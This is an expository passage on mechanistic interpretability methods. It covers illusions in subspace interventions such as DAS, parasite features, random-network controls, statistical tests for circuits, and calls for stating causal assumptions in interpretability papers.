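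Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) signal which name position to avoid, and the name movers in later layers use this signal. The MLP of layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a single direction that carries the position signal, first among this MLP's 3,072 neurons and then in the residual stream just after it. They swapped the activation along this direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap makes the model predict the repeated name. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

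They checked each direction using the fact that an MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768. At least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons therefore have no effect on the MLP's output. These directions span the null space of the weights. We can split any direction into a part inside the null space and a remainder. If swapping along the remainder alone works much worse than swapping along the full direction, the original swap depended on activity that doesn't affect the MLP's output.

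Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect where the three main name movers attend.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
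| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its ignored part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP slightly raises the probability of the right name relative to the other. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything the model has computed at that position passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the swap.

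In another test, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names, and still found a direction that worked, with an even stronger effect. Such a direction exists because the MLP's neurons receive the position signal from the residual stream, so their activations differ between the two kinds of sentence, and the output weights can write in almost any direction, including the one that the name movers read. The researchers therefore expect to find such a direction in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

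ROME, a method developed by Kevin Meng and colleagues, overwrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights. Peter Hase and colleagues found that it works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues argue that dormant paths explain this. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction, and the effect almost vanished when they removed that direction's null-space part. An edit is allowed to use a dormant path, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

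### Can a genuine variable fail the null-space test?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a network's inputs determine the directions in which its activations vary, and nothing keeps that variation out of the next step's null space. A direction that captures a genuine variable will therefore usually include some activity that the next step ignores.

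They apply the null-space test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping the remainder from the run on 5 into the run on 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the direction fails the test even though it carries the signal.

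This result depends on not rescaling the remainder, which is shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length one. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, so nothing is lost, although a footnote in the reply incorrectly states that rescaling would make the loss worse. But the false diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine unit. The test can't pick out the genuine direction in this network under either convention, so the reply's conclusion holds even though its calculation needs correcting.

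Wu and colleagues also argue that a change of coordinates can make the false direction look genuine. In the two-dimensional case, let p = d + s and q = d − s, so that s = (p − q)/2. In these coordinates, the layer carries two copies of the variable, p and q, which affect the output with opposite signs. On both inputs p equals q, so their effects cancel. Swapping along the diagonal changes p but not q, which reveals the effect of one copy.

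Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is algebraically possible but find it implausible for real MLPs, because it would require strong signals that cancel almost exactly in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Their result with random weights supports this view, since it shows that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failed search, since their own study of Alpaca found IIAs of around 85% even on unfamiliar prompts. They also distrust the fall in logit difference as a measure, because if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves although the model's behaviour has barely changed. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, far larger than in that example,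 so a fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one component when several contribute to the same signal.

The objection to another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using a single pair of facts for both training and testing. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so its success is no evidence that it carries a variable. Wu and colleagues say they would never use DAS this way, and that a direction should work on facts it was not trained on.

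They also reran the search on indirect objects. IIA for the position signal was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 4% in its MLP. No single head scored above 0%, and the two that Wang and colleagues had identified in this layer together scored less than 20%. Both teams' results place the signal in the attention heads and the residual stream, with very little in the MLP.

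The original experiments show that a swap can change the output through a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, and the reply shows that a large null-space part isn't enough to call a direction false. Neither establishes how often a direction with a high IIA is false, because the disputed direction in GPT-2 had a very low IIA.

### Leaving the range of natural activations

In the two-dimensional case, the swap produced the state (0, 1), which neither input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies how often interventions create unnatural states and when this matters.

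Suppose the natural states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The researchers prove that swaps always stay within the natural range only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. A convex range (one with no holes or dents) meets this condition only if it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates we swap.

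According to the study, researchers often don't test whether their interventions produce realistic states, even though some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. The study tested the realism of activations produced by three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task. It used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than one natural sample was from another. The researchers stress that this doesn't make earlier conclusions wrong.

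Some departures from naturally occurring activations are harmless. A change inside the null space of the next layer's weights can't affect that layer's result. Similarly, if the network uses only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 2 to 5 leaves the output the same, even if the new combination of values never occurs naturally. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A null-space change doesn't undermine a claim about the next layer's total output, but it could undermine a claim about what each neuron contributes to that total.

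The study illustrates a harmful departure with a network in which three hidden units read four activations:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The answer is A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a B into an A, we add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A as intended. But in this new state u₁ and u₂ are both zero, so the whole effect comes from u₃, which is zero on all four natural states. The researchers call this a hidden pathway.

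As a check, they suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In this example the answer then goes back to B, which they take as confirmation that the effect was unnatural. But this check is too strict. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network classifies that average as B, so an intervention could fail the check without using a hidden pathway.

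A departure can also seem harmless until the context changes. An extended version of the network has a third possible answer, C, whose score rises with a context value c. The altered state gives the answer A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is above. No natural state gives C unless c exceeds 1.25. An experiment that tried only values of c below 0.75 would miss the problem, and nobody can test a language model in every context.

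### Keeping swaps close to natural states

The proposed correction adds a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, we collect natural activations from inputs on which the high-level variables already have the values that the swap should produce. Their average, h_target, is what the swapped activations should resemble. The loss becomes

Loss = DAS loss + ε × [½‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target)]

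where ε sets the weight of the penalty and cos is the cosine similarity. In the two-dimensional case, the natural state with d = 1 is (1, 0), so the penalty would pull the swapped state away from (0, 1) and towards a point where the output doesn't change. The search could then no longer satisfy both parts of the loss.

On the Alpaca task, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. Another version drops the DAS loss and compares only the directions assigned to the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA of 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary loss. Directions trained this way also worked better on a group of classes left out of training. Across the runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variance in how well the directions transferred.

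The penalty requires natural examples with the right combination of values. The Alpaca dataset contained few of these because prices vary continuously, so the researchers had to generate more. The penalty also treats harmless and harmful departures alike. The researchers warn that even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. They tested transfer to new classes only on artificial data.

### Parasite features

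Sutter and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, describe a broader problem that includes the illusion in GPT-2 as a special case. It requires two directions:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is male or female.
- A steering direction changes the output when we move along it, for example from "is" to "are".

A parasite feature combines the directions for two properties, so that a swap changes the second property according to the first, although the model never connects them. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. For example, a language model can use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are". The null-space test may therefore miss the combination, because gender does affect some outputs. Measuring how far the swapped activations depart from natural ones may miss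 it too, because they can resemble activations that the model produces on other inputs.

If the alignment map is linear, swapping one coordinate has the form

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the swap reads and w is the direction in which it writes. With a rotation, r and w have to be the same. Other invertible linear maps allow them to differ, so a swap can read gender and write mostly number.

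Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three conditions. First, along the discriminative direction, all inputs of one class lie above some value D and all inputs of the other lie below −D. Second, along the steering direction, the model gives one answer above some value S and the other answer below −S. Third, the two directions are not parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + S) / 2D

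Here "gap" is the shortest distance between any natural state and a steering threshold, "max" is the furthest that any natural state lies from zero along the steering direction, and "spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

To see why these conditions are enough, let k be the distance a swap moves the state along the steering direction per unit of difference along the discriminative direction. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2D, so the swap always reaches the other answer if k is at least (max + S)/(2D). Inputs from the same class differ by at most the spread, so the swap never crosses a threshold if k is below gap/spread. The third condition guarantees that some k satisfies both. For example, with D = 1, S = 0.5, max = 2, gap = 1.5 and spread = 0.5, any k between 1.25 and 3 works. None of the conditions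 requires the model to use the first property to determine the second.

The proof also requires the model's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, a condition the theorem omits. Replacing an input's activations with themselves changes nothing, so if the algorithm outputs "are" after "the woman" and the model normally outputs "is", no map can make them agree on that swap.

A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify a difference because they read and write along the same direction. In the two-dimensional case, a difference of 2 in d became a change of only 1 in s. The classes therefore have to be much further apart, with D greater than max + S, and the states within each class can vary only by a limited amount. These conditions are harder to meet, but the theorem shows that restricting the search to rotations doesn't rule out parasite features.

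### Making "the woman" take a plural verb

In the experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates. The swap replaces only the first coordinate.

For their first task, the researchers hypothesised a deliberately absurd algorithm that gives male subjects a singular verb and female subjects a plural one, so "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Yet they used the slightly more flexible maps to find directions in many layers of Pythia-1B through which a subject's gender strongly influenced the verb. They trained the maps to leave the model's preference unchanged for swaps between subjects of the same gender, which avoids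 the problem with the missing assumption.

Rotations had a weaker effect than the more flexible maps in Pythia, but not in every model. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation and the best of the more flexible maps each raised the odds of the intended verb form by a factor of about 12. In Qwen2-1.5B, the factor was about 8 for the best rotation and about 17 for the best of the more flexible maps. So DAS with an ordinary rotation may also find variables like this one.

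In another test, Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" was positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the answer depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food, regardless of the adjectives. On new words, swapping between the two topics made the intended answer 37 times as likely relative to the other answer.

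Nobody would mistake these for real mechanisms, so they are harmless in themselves. A parasite feature becomes a problem when researchers would seriously consider the algorithm.

### The carried 1 in Llama

The second main task was such a case. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, no method had isolated the variable for the carried 1 when Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81.

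With the slightly more flexible maps, these swaps succeeded at a high rate on new sums and worked best at layer 20. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the carried 1 had been there all along and that rotations were too restrictive to find it, though that would be a reasonable conclusion from this result alone.

They first mapped the two-dimensional plane that the search had found. For each point, they moved a random test prompt's activations there and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. To raise or lower the answer by 10, they had to move along the other diagonal. So the direction that separates the inputs in this plane is different from the one that controls the answer. The plane for the gender task had the same layout.

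As a control, they mapped the plane for a variable that Pythia does use, whether the subject is singular or plural. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. The same direction both separated the inputs and changed the output. This shows that the layout found for the carried 1 doesn't simply result from using this kind of map.

Sutter and colleagues next removed the plane from Llama's activations at layer 20. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Changing the activations in the plane could control the answer, but removing the plane barely reduced accuracy. They acknowledge that later components can compensate for the removal, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses the plane. They couldn't run a similar test on the gender task because the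 model doesn't follow that rule.

Finally, they changed the algorithm so that a carry added some number from 1 to 9 to the answer instead of 10. With 3, for example, copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. Swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number they tried. Computing a variable that adds 3 whenever the last digits produce a carry would not help Llama add, so success with 10 is weak evidence that it computes the actual carry.

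*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives a further reason for doubt, because it found that the same model has computed the total by the end of layer 18, using neurons that track remainders. A carried 1 at layer 20 would come too late to help with the addition, although a direction that raises or lowers the finished total could still change the answer. The model might still compute a carried 1 in an earlier layer, or store it in a form that no linear map can isolate.

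## Controls and statistical tests for causal claims

Swaps of the carried 1 succeeded at a high rate in Llama, but several further checks were needed to show that this proved little. The simplest check of this kind is to run the same method on a network that can't have learned the behaviour, such as one with random weights. If the method also finds an explanation there, finding one in the trained network means little.

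### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar findings from neural networks with random weights. Probes read information from these networks accurately, sparse autoencoders find features that look meaningful, and maps of which pixels matter still look plausible after the weights are randomised. Circuit searches and causal abstraction also return explanations for random networks.

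Some of these findings come from running too many tests. If we check 1,000 neurons for a link with some property at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance, and a standard correction removes them. Other findings survive the correction because a random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input. To catch these, we can apply the whole method to B random networks as well as the trained one, and calculate

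p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5%.

*Dead Salmons* tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. In the first, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. They beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT in any layer. In the second, predicting parts of speech, probes did significantly better on BERT than on the random versions only in the middle layers. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160M's activations. The model's word embeddings, before any layer had run, already accounted for about 45% of the variance, and layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers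 did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically significant by the last layers.

BERT's other layers may still contain the information. A word like "awful" indicates a review's sentiment before any layer has run, and random layers transform that information without destroying it. A probe can therefore beat guessing by using information that was already in the input, so we compare it with a probe on a random network to measure what training added. To isolate other factors, we can shuffle the labels, reset a single block of the network, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Most of these controls take little compute because they don't require training a new model.

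A random-network control can't show that an explanation of the trained network is correct. The rule that gives female subjects a plural verb could pass the control and still be false, because it relies on a direction that changes "is" to "are", which a model has to learn.

### What more data can fix

*Dead Salmons* includes the control in a broader proposal to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which explanations they would consider, and how they measure error. An explanation's risk is its average error over those questions. If the questions are interchange interventions and the error is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, the risk is 1 − IIA.

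This makes it easier to see what has gone wrong when an explanation fails:

- The estimate is noisy, so another sample of inputs would give a different answer.
- No explanation under consideration fits well, so even the lowest risk is high.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The error measures something other than the claim, as when a probe's accuracy supports a statement about what the network uses.

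More data fixes only the first. The third requires new kinds of intervention or a narrower set of candidates, as with the two redundant copies of one bit. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see this.

### Six circuits on trial

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt at formal tests for circuits. Three of their tests are strict:

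- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should each outscore the other about half the time (within ten percentage points).
- Independence: after we ablate the circuit, the score of what is left should be statistically unrelated to the full network's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it usually does.

They applied these tests to two transformers compiled from known programs and to four circuits that researchers had found by hand.

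| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years ("from 1517 to 15") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes each of these tests if the data provide no significant evidence against it, so it can pass because the sample is small. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

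Every head in the indirect object circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which ablates other heads before the one being tested. Shi and colleagues instead removed one edge at a time from otherwise intact circuits. They found that about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and half of those in the circuit for predicting years, made little difference.

Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and years matched the full model better than random circuits that kept 90% of the model's edges, so they were clearly not arbitrary. Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating the same number of random edges outside it. But damage is an unreliable guide, because with resampling, ablating the indirect object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model.

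These results, now dated, come from GPT-2 small and even smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues warned that circuits are sensitive to the experimental set-up. Later work on indirect object identification supported this warning, as scores changed with the type of ablation and the order of the names.

### Error bars for researchers who keep looking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that we decided in advance how many interventions to run. In practice, researchers watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks convincing. Each check adds another chance of error, so if we check an average at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of the ten confidence intervals misses the true value is about 19%, not 5%.

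Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces these intervals with ones that hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version splits the permitted error δ (here 5%) among all possible sample sizes n:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)
half-width = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n )

The δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that any of the intervals ever misses the true value is at most 5%. This guarantee requires wider intervals. At n = 2,000 the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of bound when we fix the number of runs at 2,000 beforehand.

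A second version uses betting to narrow the interval. For each candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will be higher or lower than m. Each score multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ sets the bet's size and direction. If m is the true average, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, so we can rule out any m for which the gambler does. Suppose every score is 0.972 and λ is 0.5, the largest bet allowed. For m = 0.90, the money grows by 3.6% per run and passes 20 dollars after 85 runs, which rules out 0.90.

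These numbers are close to a real case. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on altered indirect object sentences while restoring the activations of 13 heads from the original sentences. On average, this recovered 0.972 of the original logit difference. After 2,000 runs, the confidence interval's half-width was about 0.070 with the simple method and 0.005 with betting. Betting took 102 runs to establish that recovery was at least 0.90, and the simple method took 1,875. Restoring just three heads recovered 0.964. The betting intervals for three and 13 heads overlap, so these figures alone don't show that the other ten heads help. Testing both sets on the same sentences would compare them more precisely.

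High recovery is compatible with the failures that Shi and colleagues reported, because restoring 13 heads leaves the rest of the model running, while their equivalence test requires the circuit to work without the rest of the model. Asiaee also counts any recovery above 1 as exactly 1, which would hide the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found when they ablated edges.

Choosing interventions in response to earlier results can also bias the plain average. Suppose 90% of possible swaps always succeed and the other 10% succeed half the time, so the true score is 95%. If we look for failures until the second kind makes up half our sample, the plain average falls to 75%. We can correct this by weighting each result by that kind of swap's share of the original distribution, divided by its share of our sample. The weights here are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which bring the average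 back to 95%. Drawing a fixed share of swaps from the original distribution keeps the weights from becoming too large. In Asiaee's experiments, however, ordinary sampling had a lower median number of runs than either of two adaptive methods that pursued failures. It took 88 runs to reject a poor summary, against 118 for the better adaptive method, and 1,217 to certify a good one, against 1,708.

A valid interval also doesn't show whether we chose the right interventions. One reduced version of a digit classifier matched the original in 99% of cases when each internal coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. A narrow interval doesn't make a meaningless score meaningful, either. For the absurd versions of the carried 1, more swaps would only have given a more precise estimate of the success rate.

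### When every remaining explanation agrees

Instead of measuring one explanation more precisely, we can look for interventions that separate it from its rivals. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Collect all the candidate models that match the observed data.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two of them disagree.
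3. Run it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the survivors.

If the true model was among the initial candidates, correct results never eliminate it. Every remaining candidate must then agree with it on all interventions within the limit, including those nobody ran. Several candidates may remain, but they can differ only on interventions beyond the limit.

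The test case uses images of three coloured digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The answer is yes if the selected digit is at least 5. In all the observed images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could get every answer right by reading colour instead of shape. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no mistakes on new ones. When the researchers edited a single digit, these networks disagreed with the shape rule 26% of the time, exactly as often as a pure colour rule does. Testing on more unedited images would not have revealed this disagreement, because the two rules give the same answers on them.

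Khanzadeh and colleagues then audited 18 networks on ten images each. They trained nine with colour following size to varying degrees, and built six to use a known mixture of shape and colour. Across these 15 networks, the candidates included the true model for 96% of the images. All 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate, meaning that the surviving candidates' predicted probabilities were within 0.05 of the network's on every permitted intervention. Changing a digit's colour from fully green to fully red has a cost of 1. At a cost limit of 0.5, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, with a total cost of 4.0, compared with 33.9 for random edits. For the remaining 4% of images, 12% of the certificates were false.

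In each of the last three networks, one unit appears to hold the pointer's value, but the network selects a digit by a separate route that bypasses it. Every candidate model assumes that changing this unit changes the selection, and because they all agree, the method never tests the assumption. When the permitted interventions included setting this unit, and the cost limit was 1, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these. Random checks are inefficient for choosing among candidates, but they can reveal that all the candidates are wrong. If the remaining candidates mispredict the results of 5% of interventions, 60 random interventions have a 95% chance of revealing an error.

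The networks in this audit have one unit for each digit by design. In a language model, researchers would first have to locate each variable, and a mistake at that stage could produce the same kind of false certificate.

### Do papers state their assumptions?

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. One such assumption is that the true model is among the candidates. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls for researchers to disclose these assumptions and gives others. For example, a claim based on activation patching assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and a claim based on DAS assumes that the search hasn't found a spurious alignment.

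An audit of ten interpretability papers found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy, where they needed to state an assumption. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how coders' disagreements were settled.

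The second audit is weak evidence because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They could not find a section in the main text, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed assumptions was also low (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first audit did search the main texts, but it had a single coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling them. That audit shows that prominent papers omit such sections, but not how common the omission is.

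Their proposal doesn't depend on these counts. A paper should:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons to believe them.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the results change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain what would be left of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

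Lin and Liu accept that such lists could become a formality. The fourth item is the most useful because it would have prompted researchers to look for dormant routes before relying on subspace swaps.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lower two rungs, association and intervention, correspond to reading activations and changing them. The top rung, counterfactuals, covers questions such as whether a given change to a chatbot's activations would have made it refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

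In a pilot study of 50 papers by Joshi and colleagues, 53.5% of claims were judged to use language that could suggest a higher rung than the method reached, such as referring to "the circuit" after a patching experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 made these judgements with some human checking. When the same model repeated the task from a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings are right. They also classify "encodes" inconsistently, placing it on the top rung in the pilot study's guide but on the bottom rung in their checklist for authors.

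They also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, which seems too strong for a single known prompt. We can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed. If we ablate a name mover head and let the backup heads respond, the model may still give the right name, so the head looks unnecessary. If we hold the backup heads at their original values, the same head may look essential. Both results are correct, so anyone claiming that the head is necessary has to specify whether the backup heads could respond.

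Each kind of claim in the table needs its own test. For each test, researchers should state the inputs and interventions they used and report intervals that account for how they chose those inputs and interventions.

| Claim | Test it needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These parts are sufficient | Ablate everything else and compare outputs input by input; use a verifier to cover a small region of inputs | Other parts may be sufficient too |
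| These parts are necessary | Ablate them, state whether other parts may respond, and compare with ablating random parts | The ablation may have disrupted something else |
| This circuit is minimal | Remove single parts, then combinations, and state the grade of minimality | Unless it is cardinally minimal, a smaller circuit may exist elsewhere |
| This explanation is unique | List the rivals, intervene where they disagree until one remains, then add random interventions | The true explanation may not be on the list |
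| The network implements this algorithm | Swap values on new kinds of input with a restricted alignment map; compare with ineffective swaps and random networks; check that the direction separating the inputs also controls the output | Another algorithm may predict the same results, and the verdict depends on which maps we allow |
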